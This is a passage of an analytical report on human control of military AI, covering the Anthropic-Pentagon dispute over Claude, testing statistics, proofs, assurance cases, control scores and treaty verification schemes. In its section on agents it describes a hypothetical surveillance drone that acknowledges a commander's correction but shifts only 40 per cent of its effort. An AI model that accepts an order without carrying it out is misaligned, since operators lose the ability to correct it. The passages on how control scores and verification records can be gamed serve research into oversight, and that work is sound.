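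Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The war in Iran began two days later, while Claude was still part of Maven. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude's use in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Responsible Statecraft reported that the military would keep using Claude in Iran until it found a replacement.

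Varella quotes Amodei as arguing that the most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that the necessary oversight did not yet exist. The supplier of a component may know its weaknesses better than the army that buys it. The Pentagon argued that a company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and it also feared that Anthropic could change the model. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this fear as reasonable, writing that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

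The courts have split, because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation illegal, ruling that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

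The limit Anthropic fought for would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. It covered fully autonomous weapons, whereas Maven supports decisions that people formally make. An officer could approve every Maven recommendation in seconds without breaching the limit. To prevent such a strike, a supplier would need terms on how people use the output, such as a requirement to check each target against a second source, and a way to verify compliance. Anthropic probably could not see how people used a classified system run through another company's software.

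The dispute also shows why it is difficult to rely on a supplier for safeguards. A limit built into the model is stronger than a contract clause because it doesn't depend on the customer's obedience, but the court accepted the possibility of such limits as a reason to exclude the company. The Pentagon's concern about hidden or changeable limits is fair, since a model that began refusing halfway through an operation could endanger soldiers. That concern would be weaker if the supplier disclosed the limits beforehand and the military could test them.

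Other suppliers can also take the work. Hours after the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, its reported wording is that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can therefore loosen this limit by changing its own rules. American policy doesn't require a person in the loop, and the Pentagon is rewriting it. At the Geneva talks in early March, the American delegation would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

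## Whether control can be demonstrated before use

Dario Amodei argued that the most advanced models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This raises the question of what evidence could show, before a weapon is used, that it is reliable and under human control. A government that says a weapon meets both conditions is claiming at least that the machine does what its specification requires, that the specification captures the moral and legal reasons that ought to govern a strike, and that the people in charge can intervene and do so when they should.

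Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. A munition that strikes only vehicles matching its target profile meets its specification, even if the profile also fits a truck carrying wounded soldiers. An officer may never press an abort button that works well. Engineers have good methods for testing machines, but weaker ones for testing specifications and officers.

### How many trials are enough

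Suppose testers want to show that the weapon by the river strikes something outside its target profile in fewer than one in 1,000 engagements. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers choose *n* so that a weapon with a failure rate of *p* would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

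n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the weapon passes that many trials without a failure, the testers have 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below *p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one failure occurs, demonstrating a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. A weapon with a true failure rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, still has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials, and so failing the test. If testers dismiss that failure as a fluke and repeat the test until they get a clean run, the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds.

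The acceptable failure rate depends partly on how often an army uses the weapon. In the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in about six weeks. At that volume, one failure in 1,000 would mean about 13 wrong strikes.

### When the trials stop counting

The formula assumes that the trials contain the same mix of situations as real use. Suppose testers run 2,995 trials without a failure, but only 30 involve an ambulance with a muddy red cross. Those 30 trials can't rule out a failure rate of 9 per cent on such ambulances. If the enemy is evacuating its wounded when the weapon is deployed, and these ambulances are therefore more common than in the trials, the rate of one in 1,000 no longer applies. The think tank CNAS (2025) similarly warns that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

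An enemy can make the mismatch much worse. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a 2025 symposium, in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors no longer recognised them. Random trials measure how often a weapon meets a scene that fools it, but an enemy can look for such a scene and reproduce it. A weapon that fails in one scene out of 10,000 will probably pass the test, and may then fail nearly every time against an enemy who has found that scene. The tyres make the weapon overlook a tank, but a different trick might make it fire at a decoy beside a clinic. Testers can hire a team to attack the weapon in this way, but if the team finds nothing, that result can't be converted into a failure rate, because it depends on how inventive the team was.

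An update can also void the result, because the trials tested the old software. If testers can manage 20 realistic trials a day, 2,995 trials take 150 days. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a January 2026 Pentagon strategy memo sets a goal of putting vendors' latest AI models into use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Thirty days at the same pace would allow 600 trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 200 but not one in 1,000.

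The memo also calls for eliminating "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. Pete Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon has detailed procedures for testing AI, including the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of autonomous systems. Some of the barriers may be slow, unnecessary paperwork, but the required number of trials depends on the failure rate that the army wants to rule out.

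Simulation can save some testing time. A computer may run 30,000 simulated trials overnight, and testers can feed recorded footage to the old and new versions of a model and inspect every scene where the outputs differ. This comparison would show if a model retrained to find camouflaged trucks now misses more muddy ambulances, provided the recordings include some. Neither method would show how the model handles something nobody has recorded or thought to simulate.

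Testing each part separately doesn't solve the problem either. If a targeting chain has six layers and each exists in three versions, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations. Running 2,995 trials on each would require almost 2.2 million in total. Testers can choose 18 combinations that together include every pair of versions, but Zhang and colleagues found updates to AI agents that were safe in pairs but unsafe when three were combined. An army could instead approve a few combinations, test those thoroughly, and prevent the weapon from launching with any other.

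### What a mathematical proof can cover

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. Engineers describe a program and its surroundings in mathematical terms, then prove that no sequence of inputs allowed by the description leads to a forbidden result. It works well for a simple rule in the last layer of a weapon, such as

strike only if (position is inside the area) and (time is before the limit) and (no abort order has arrived)

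The proof can assume that the recognition model might output anything. As long as no command can reach the warhead without passing this check, the weapon will follow the rule even if the model labels every bus a tank, which no number of trials could guarantee. The proof still holds after the model is updated, unless the update also changes the check or creates a way around it.

But the proof holds only if its assumptions do. The program checks the weapon's estimated position, not its true one, so false GPS signals could put the weapon two kilometres outside the area while the check still passes. Engineers can allow for ordinary errors. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 30 metres and the blast reaches 50 metres, they can set the limit 80 metres inside the real boundary. The 30-metre figure still has to come from tests, and an enemy may be able to cause larger errors. Similarly, engineers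 can prove that the weapon won't strike after it receives an abort order, but not that the order will get through. Requiring the weapon to receive a fresh confirmation before each strike removes that weakness.

Nobody can prove in this way that a recognition model correctly distinguishes combatants from civilians. The proof would need a mathematical definition of a combatant in terms of pixels, and none exists, because identical pictures of a man with a rifle may show either a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. For some models, engineers can prove that slightly brightening a picture won't change its label, but this doesn't show that the label is correct.

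*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning a mission plan into legal clauses that a machine can execute. Before launch, the control system sends some of the clauses to the device, whose own hardware enforces them. When the device reconnects, it returns a record of its decisions, and the control system checks the remaining clauses. The worked example is a fictional exercise with a search-and-rescue drone. The proposal also covers rules of engagement and the commander's intent, but it suits limits on area and time better because rules of engagement and intent often depend on things no sensor can measure.

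### Testing the specification and the people

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process in which operational, legal and other criteria narrow a pool of candidates in stages. A target profile contains only measurable criteria, so a state defending its specification would have to show, for every other criterion, that a person applies it before launch or that the weapon never operates where it matters.

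Testers can look for gaps by asking lawyers, medics and officers who didn't write the profile to describe situations and decide what the weapon should do in each. Their list might include a marked ambulance, a supply truck carrying wounded, a crew trying to surrender, and a requisitioned truck that has been returned to its owner. Testers then compare these answers with what the specification requires. If it requires a strike on the truck carrying wounded, the fault is in the specification, and a machine that follows it correctly will hit the truck.

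This method can't produce a 95 per cent figure, because nobody has a complete list of situations to sample from. The experts will also disagree about some cases, especially those that depend on proportionality. A state can truthfully say that its specification gives acceptable answers in the cases on the list, and that independent people tried hard to find other cases.

Testers can plant errors in realistic exercises to see whether people intervene when they should. They can partly determine whether people are able to intervene by adding up the delays. If an officer needs 10 seconds to notice a problem and 15 to decide, and the data link needs 3 to deliver the order, the order arrives after 28 seconds, too late to stop a weapon that commits itself 20 seconds after the problem appears. Testers should measure these times with tired officers and a jammed link, because times measured in a quiet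 laboratory will be too short.

AI agents that make their own plans need a further test, because they may accept an order without acting on it. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) suggests testing this by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the operator intended. In a hypothetical example, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo would certify an agent only if the ratio was at least 0.9 for large corrections and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

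Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would drop the requirement that people be able to intervene. Hua adopts a test from the lawyer Alan Schuller, under which the law requires no further human control while a learning weapon operates if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua adds that where engineers can program such a weapon to minimise civilian harm, they should make its compliance as predictable as possible, not just reasonably so.

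The test has the advantage of addressing unlawful strikes directly, but it relies entirely on evidence about the machine and its specification. That evidence is weakest for weapons that keep learning. An army that still allows intervention has some protection if its tests turn out to be wrong.

### An assurance case for the search by the river

Trials, proofs, expert reviews and exercises produce different kinds of evidence, and someone has to decide whether that evidence is sufficient as a whole. Engineers in other fields use an *assurance case*, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The argument breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. Safety standards for cars and self-driving vehicles promote the method.

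The main claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US defence department, is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". A weapon could in principle meet that claim with nobody in charge, so it doesn't address human control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) comes closer. It sketches a case to show that government AI is under civilian control, and requires the case to record *defeaters*, facts that would make a claim fail, such as an untested model update or an exercise in which officials can't work out who lawfully issued an order. It argues that a case without defeaters merely justifies a decision.

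For the officer by the river, the main claim might be that the commander and the officer control which vehicles the weapon strikes during a two-hour search of the east road, using named versions of the software. The supporting claims could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon stays in its area and stops after two hours | A proof of the onboard limits, and flights with false GPS signals | A position error larger than the margin |
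| It strikes only vehicles that fit the profile | 2,995 realistic trials without a failure | An update, or a new enemy trick |
| The profile leaves out vehicles that the commander must spare | A review by lawyers and medics who didn't write it | Wounded soldiers in unmarked trucks |
| The officer can stop a strike and does so when necessary | Timed abort tests under jamming, and planted errors | A lost link, or an officer who approves planted errors |
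| Someone understands the weapon and answers for it | A named commander who can explain what it fails to distinguish | Nobody knows which version is loaded |

The army already knows that the enemy moves its wounded in supply trucks, so the claim about the profile has failed before launch. Better results in the other rows can't make up for this. The commander has to change the mission, for instance by ruling out attacks on the road during the evacuation, and then make the case again for the smaller mission.

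*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) similarly recommends limiting the safety claims for a robot at a nuclear site to its autonomous parts, using proven technology elsewhere, and specifying how the robot handles failures without human help.

An assurance case still depends on somebody's judgement of whether the trials were realistic enough, and the people who write the case usually want the weapon approved. The army could pay a separate team to look for defeaters and publish at least the main claim and its limits, though outsiders might not be able to check the rest. The case also goes out of date as the weapon changes. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* recommends tracking every change after deployment, which for a weapon would mean rechecking the claims that depend on a part each time that part is updated.

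### Weapons that change after approval

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. According to the Lieber Institute post, American lawyers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They also consider how the military plans to use it and may recommend training or limits. A weapon could pass all three tests even if nobody could stop it after launch, so a favourable review is not in itself evidence of control.

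A review also covers the weapon only as it was when it was reviewed. Under US Army rules, a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. It isn't clear whether retraining counts. If engineers retrain the recognition model to find tanks covered in tyres, the weapon's intended use stays the same, but its effects may change because the new model might also react to a farm trailer stacked with tyres. The post urges the Army to settle the question.

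The post also argues that a central office can't keep up with changes that troops may need within hours. Legal advisers in the field could make a first assessment, or a regional headquarters could review modifications to a system that the central office had already approved. These proposals would speed up the legal opinion but not the testing it depends on. A brigade's lawyer can read a test report in an afternoon, but if the engineers have had time for only 50 trials, the lawyer can't rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent.

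The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft deals with retraining more clearly. It calls for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. A retrained recognition model could easily qualify. But the draft only says that states "should" do this, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints that it treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations when they ought to be obligations. Some participants also wanted new training for users when AI systems are updated. Without a binding treaty, each state still decides which updates need a review.

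Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes an American solution, the *predetermined change control plan*. In this plan, a manufacturer states how it may change its software and which measurable requirements the software must continue to meet. Once the regulator approves the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software within those limits.

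A weapons review could do the same. The plan might let engineers retrain the model to recognise new camouflage if the new version still detected muddy red crosses at least as often as the version that the lawyers had approved. The engineers would have to check this on a fixed set of images that they never used for training. The comparison with medicine has limits because enemies, unlike tumours, can change their disguises in response to a software update. An army would have to keep adding new enemy tricks to its test set and revising the plan, which would otherwise soon be out of date.

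Software that keeps learning during use is harder to fit into any such plan. The European Union's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines partly as a change not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that regulators haven't settled whether gradual drift counts as foreseen if the developer knew it would happen but not where it would lead. The trial statistics support Lundgren and Wood's doubt that an army could adequately test a weapon that alters its own program. Anything the weapon learns may make it a different system from the one tested, and it could learn something between the last trial and the first strike. Engineers can avoid this problem by letting the weapon collect data in the field but installing a retrained model only after new tests.

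### Scores for control

Some researchers want to reduce all this to a number, which would let a state set a minimum and compare weapons. An October 2026 paper on cyber weapons, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, gives each weapon a score from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and adds them up with these weights:

score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

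"Time" measures the interval between the moment a state can see what its weapon is doing and the moment the action becomes irreversible. A zero means that the two coincide. Suppose a weapon scores 1 on everything else and 0 on time:

0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90

The paper's pass mark rises with the likelihood that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 in the main example. The weapon therefore passes even though nobody has any time to intervene. Its perfect score for override doesn't make up for this, because an abort button is useless if the operator sees the harm only after it is done.

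The paper guards against this only in a footnote, which warns that the total doesn't certify compliance and that each dimension must be checked separately. The table shows how far each score could fall if the others were perfect and an assessor looked only at the total.

| Dimension | Approximate lowest score that still passes on the total | Minimum in the separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.50 | 0.85 |
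| Prediction | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Override | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0 | 0.85 |
| Audit | 0 | 0.85 |

The separate check would reject the weapon, but the paper's proposed treaty clause omits that check. Under the clause, a state is responsible for the harm its weapon does unless it can show that the weapon's total score exceeded the pass mark and that the weapon acted outside its programmed limits. A state could meet the first condition with a weapon that nobody had time to stop. The clause would close this gap if it also required the weapon to meet the minimum on every dimension.

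Even that wouldn't be enough when every target is certain to be military, because the pass mark then falls to 0.28 and the minimum for every dimension except override falls to zero. A weapon could pass both checks even if its users had no time to act and didn't understand it, and it might still do terrible damage to civilians near the target.

The scores are also uncertain. The paper rates eleven real cyber operations, which all fail, and one imaginary defensive system, which passes with 0.91. When three copies of a language model rated the same cases, all eleven operations failed again, but the imaginary system also failed, scoring between 0.80 and 0.82. The three copies agreed closely, but this is weak support for the ratings because copies of one model are likely to share errors. The paper describes its weights as illustrative and its one passing result as fragile. On this evidence, the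 score may help identify very poor control, but it can't be used to certify that control is good.

Sahoo takes the lowest of six measures instead of their sum, so a high score on one cannot offset a low score on another. The measures include how well an AI agent interprets its instructions, how far it obeys corrections, how closely its beliefs match the operator's, and how recently the two exchanged information. At the worst point in the invented drone mission, the six scores are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00. Their average, 0.78, would let the mission continue with closer monitoring, but the lowest score, 0.58, restricts the drones to reversible actions.

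Taking the minimum is safer, but it accounts only for what the six measures include, and none of them covers how long the commander has to decide or whether the commander notices errors. A single measure can also involve averaging, which can obscure a serious failure. An agent that interprets 99 instructions perfectly and gets one completely wrong scores 0.99 for interpretation, even if the one it got wrong was an order to spare a hospital. The drone that followed only 40 per cent of its correction scores 0.67 for obedience, which is above that measure's alert threshold of 0.6.

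The measure of shared beliefs has a different problem, because it uses the operator's view as the standard. Suppose an officer trusts an old record that labels a school as a military facility, and the software finds evidence of children there. Their assessments differ, so the control score falls, even though the software is responding to the reason that matters most. The score would rise again if the software used the old label.

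## Whether outsiders can verify control

An army may have good evidence that its people control a weapon, but foreign governments, courts and parliaments seldom see it. They usually have only wreckage, satellite images, witnesses and the army's own account. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. According to Asia Times's summary of a New York Times report, someone had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and software on board then chose exactly what to hit, probably the propane tanks. Outsiders can't tell from the debris whether anyone had approved that target.

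### One drone, two programs

Altmann (2024) reports in *Verification Is Possible* that about 40 countries own armed drones. The same drone can wait for a remote command or attack by itself, depending on its software. Inspectors could ask to read the software, but armed forces would consider that far too intrusive. Even if the armed forces agreed, they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A United States commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for such weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to verify it.

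A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays, machine guns and the mounting points under a wing. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is too late, since too many countries already have these vehicles and won't give them up.

A duty of human control is harder to check than a ban on autonomous weapons. An inspector could tell from the software that a weapon needs a command before it fires, but not whether the officer who gives the command has thought about the target. The programs that drew up the target list are at headquarters, where states are even less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

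### What inspectors can measure

Nuclear inspectors can check treaty compliance with physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this case with AI. Experts from rival countries can read the same neutron counter and agree on the result, but no instrument gives a comparable reading of what an AI system will do.

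Chemical weapons are a closer parallel, because many of their ingredients have civilian uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that inspectors visit declared factories and storage sites, test samples for traces of chemical agents, and compare each state's declarations with trade and factory records. A member state can also request a surprise "challenge inspection" of another, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. Unlike a nerve agent, which can leave traces in soil or on equipment, a program that an army deletes and replaces may leave nothing for an inspector to find.

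The danger of a weapon doesn't determine how strictly states check it. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depend partly on how many checks an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, how independent they are and whether inspections happen automatically. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons scored 59. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, lower than the 36 for the Open Skies treaty, which let states fly over one another's territory, even though germ weapons are far more dangerous than anything Open Skies covered.

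Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but their explanation is discouraging for autonomous weapons because many states of unequal power are developing them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a low priority for them.

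### A sealed record of each attack

Since nobody can confirm beforehand that a drone will wait for a human command, one could instead check afterwards whether it did. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this without making armies reveal their secrets during a war. With Altmann's later additions, it works as follows:

1. A state registers its remotely operated weapons with an international treaty organisation. The operator and the commander who answer for an attack have personal codes, perhaps stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
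2. The control station records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fires.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a computer takes the part of the recording that covers the choice of target and the order, and calculates a *hash* from it. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint of the data.
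4. A tamper-proof device at the station stores the hash and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because everyone may know how it works. The station also sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon.
5. The treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure connection. The army keeps the recordings.
6. If someone questions a strike, the organisation asks for the recording once it no longer matters to the fighting, perhaps some months later. It calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one. It can also pick strikes at random.

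A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station just beforehand, and the station would calculate both hashes.

The scheme's security depends on the hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces one of 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, and changing a single bit of the recording produces a completely different value. To substitute a doctored recording, an army would need to find one with the same hash, which would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Even if it prepared an honest and a false version together before the attack, finding a matching pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

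Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the organisation's database would learn nothing useful, because nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash. This is slightly too optimistic. The database also contains times, so a thief could see when and how often a control station had attacked, though this matters less if the information is months old.

### What the seal proves

If the hashes match, the recording has not changed since the computer calculated the hash. The timestamps can also show that the order came before the shot, and the copy on the weapon shows that the weapon and the station were in contact. An army therefore could not invent a human decision after a strike went wrong.

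But a false recording can have a valid hash. The army might feed old video into the station, or an officer might leave a key in the console for others to use. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave an order is difficult. Ordinary digital signatures don't solve this because, as *A-Tag* (2026) points out, background software can sign a file with nobody present. The paper describes a device that signs a file only after checking that a live human is there. The device deliberately doesn't identify the person, so an army would have to combine it with personal keys. Someone could also be present without paying attention.

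The records may also be incomplete, since an unregistered weapon produces no hashes. For registered weapons, inspectors could compare the shots recorded on board with the orders recorded at the station and the ammunition used. Altmann suggests further signs of cheating, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

Random checks could uncover violations that appear in the records. If one attack in 100 broke the rules, inspectors would have to open 299 recordings to be 95 per cent sure of finding a violation, just as testers need 299 trials to rule out such a failure rate. A state that was cheating would probably try to keep those attacks out of the records.

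A recording can't prove that the operator exercised judgement, but it can provide evidence that they didn't. Investigators could see if an officer approved a target after 20 seconds without opening a second source, as one Israeli officer described doing with Lavender's lists. They might learn less from it about the strike on the school at Minab, because the error lay in an old database entry. To find such errors, an army would have to seal the target file and its sources as well.

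The scheme also enforces Gubrud and Altmann's view of control, which is that a person should choose each target and order each attack, with enough information to judge the attack without relying on the machine's assessment. They would allow exceptions only for some supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells. The officer by the river, who approved a two-hour search for trucks, would break their rule. Supporters of distributed control could adapt the scheme by sealing the order before launch, including the search area, target profile, time limit and name of the officer. A court could then check whether the weapon had stayed within the order, but not whether the order was wise.

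Sealing each command is hardest where the signal fails, which is also where armies most want autonomy. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can work in these conditions. A Ukrainian pilot's station, for example, could seal only what happened before the link failed.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote attacks and hashing software is widely used. But he says researchers still need to build and test the glass boxes and study systematically how a state might cheat, so for now the scheme is only a plausible design. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that the scheme need not catch every violation. Combined with inspections and intelligence, it could make the risk of exposure outweigh the uncertain military benefit of cheating.

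### Rules built into the chip

A different approach puts the check inside the weapon's computer. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe an extra processor sealed with an AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor can report what the chip has done or block actions that break a rule. A state might use it to show that its drones require a human in the loop, without revealing the rest of their software.

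If the processor only reports, the state can stop the reports at any time, perhaps on the first day of a war. A processor that blocks forbidden actions gives a stronger guarantee, but the army might replace the whole chip with an unrestricted one. Aarne and Petrie consider this problem unsolved. They also ask how other states could confirm that the chip really controls the drone without learning too much about the drone.

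Rival states would have to trust the chip's design too. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and a hidden flaw in hardware could be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the device together, or each could supply a processor and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

Inspectors would also have to oversee the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. That may deter someone who needs thousands of chips for a data centre. But 100 drones could matter in a battle, and inspectors would have only about a 10 per cent chance of testing one of their chips. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would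 mean testing about 3 per cent of all devices, and the test would still have to detect the flaw.

Drones are also a difficult case because the proposed oversight concentrates on the most powerful AI chips, whereas Ukrainian companies guide drones with small computers. And a chip cannot easily detect whether it is in a drone, or whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

Mathematical proofs could show, without special hardware, that a particular model produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which one such proof for a language model took 803 seconds. A weapon can't wait that long before firing, but an army might produce the proof afterwards from saved data. The proof might also take less time for a drone's recognition model, which could be much smaller.

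At best, these methods prove that a known program ran and that a valid command arrived before the strike, both of which a chip can check. They don't show whether the officer who gave the command considered that the targeted truck might be carrying wounded soldiers.

### Checks inside a state

Parliaments and courts have an advantage over foreign inspectors, because they can often demand secret evidence and examine it behind closed doors. Ilse Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a thesis supported by the Dutch army, maps where such checks exist and where they are missing. Her framework divides oversight into three levels and three periods, which gives nine places to look for a check. For the Dutch armed forces, she fills them in roughly like this:

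| | Before use | During use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A UN or NATO mandate | The military's own targeting process | A public evaluation for parliament |
| People using the weapon | Rules of engagement and an assigned area | A forward air controller | A report to prosecutors after each use of a weapon |
| The weapon itself | Its control setting | Feedback in some guided weapons | Damage assessment |

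Outside oversight is weakest during operations, when the military runs the targeting process and no independent institution monitors it. Fully autonomous weapons add a second gap at this stage because nobody directs their individual actions after launch. Parliament and prosecutors must later judge events that no independent body observed.

Verdiesen proposes a method called the Glass Box, which is unrelated to Gubrud and Altmann's device of the same name. It treats the weapon's software as unknowable and checks only what people can observe. Officials first turn a value such as lawfulness into rules, then turn the rules into testable requirements, such as staying inside an assigned area. After the flight, reviewers compare the drone's route with those requirements. The results should shape the rules for the next mission.

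Checking a weapon against measurable requirements suits a parliamentary committee because its members don't need to understand the software. But like a target profile, this check misses whatever nobody has turned into a measurable requirement, such as sparing wounded soldiers in an unmarked truck.

Verdiesen's simulation of the method also leaves the main gap open, because it covers a surveillance drone before and after its flight but not during it. She assumes that communication may be impossible during the flight. The framework identifies missing checks more convincingly than it supplies them. She applied it to one type of case and says that it still needs rigorous validation.

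Her account of who should do the checking includes parliaments, courts, auditors and professional bodies. She leaves out campaigners and the press because they have no formal process and can't impose sanctions. Yet journalists have often found what official bodies missed or kept quiet. In June 2015 Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 people. The public didn't learn that the Dutch were responsible until October 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it. All the formal checks in the table's last column depend on the ministry giving an honest account.

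Sealed records would help even without a treaty. A national auditor could hold the hashes, and a court or a security-cleared committee could demand the recordings. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent register that would link every AI system to an identifiable legal person, so a judge would at least know whom to summon. But a minister might refuse to release a recording, and a prosecutor who obtained it would still have to prove what the commander knew or intended.

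### Whether an unverifiable treaty is worth having

Altmann explains that states usually want verification before they give up a weapon because an opponent that secretly kept it could defeat them. Fear of this may lead even states that meant to comply to keep some weapons. The fear is reasonable for autonomous weapons, since a state might make a whole fleet of drones autonomous with an update. A treaty without verification could also restrain open countries more than closed ones, because journalists and courts in open countries may expose violations.

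The Biological Weapons Convention supports the argument for verification, because it has no formal verification and states have notoriously violated it. But governments sometimes use verification as an excuse. Altmann says opponents of arms control have cited it to avoid arguing openly against an agreement.

Supporters of a treaty can point to bans that states regularly respect without special checks. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions require states to report on their stocks, and a monitoring group run by campaigners does much of the checking. Most of the law of war has no inspectors either, and few people consider it useless.

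States could wait a very long time for full verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

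Tefera and colleagues recommend following the example of the ban on cluster munitions. States frustrated by vetoes in Geneva agreed on a goal, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. By the researchers' count, 111 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Tefera and colleagues say the ban has made using these weapons damaging to a country's reputation, though Russia and Ukraine have used them.

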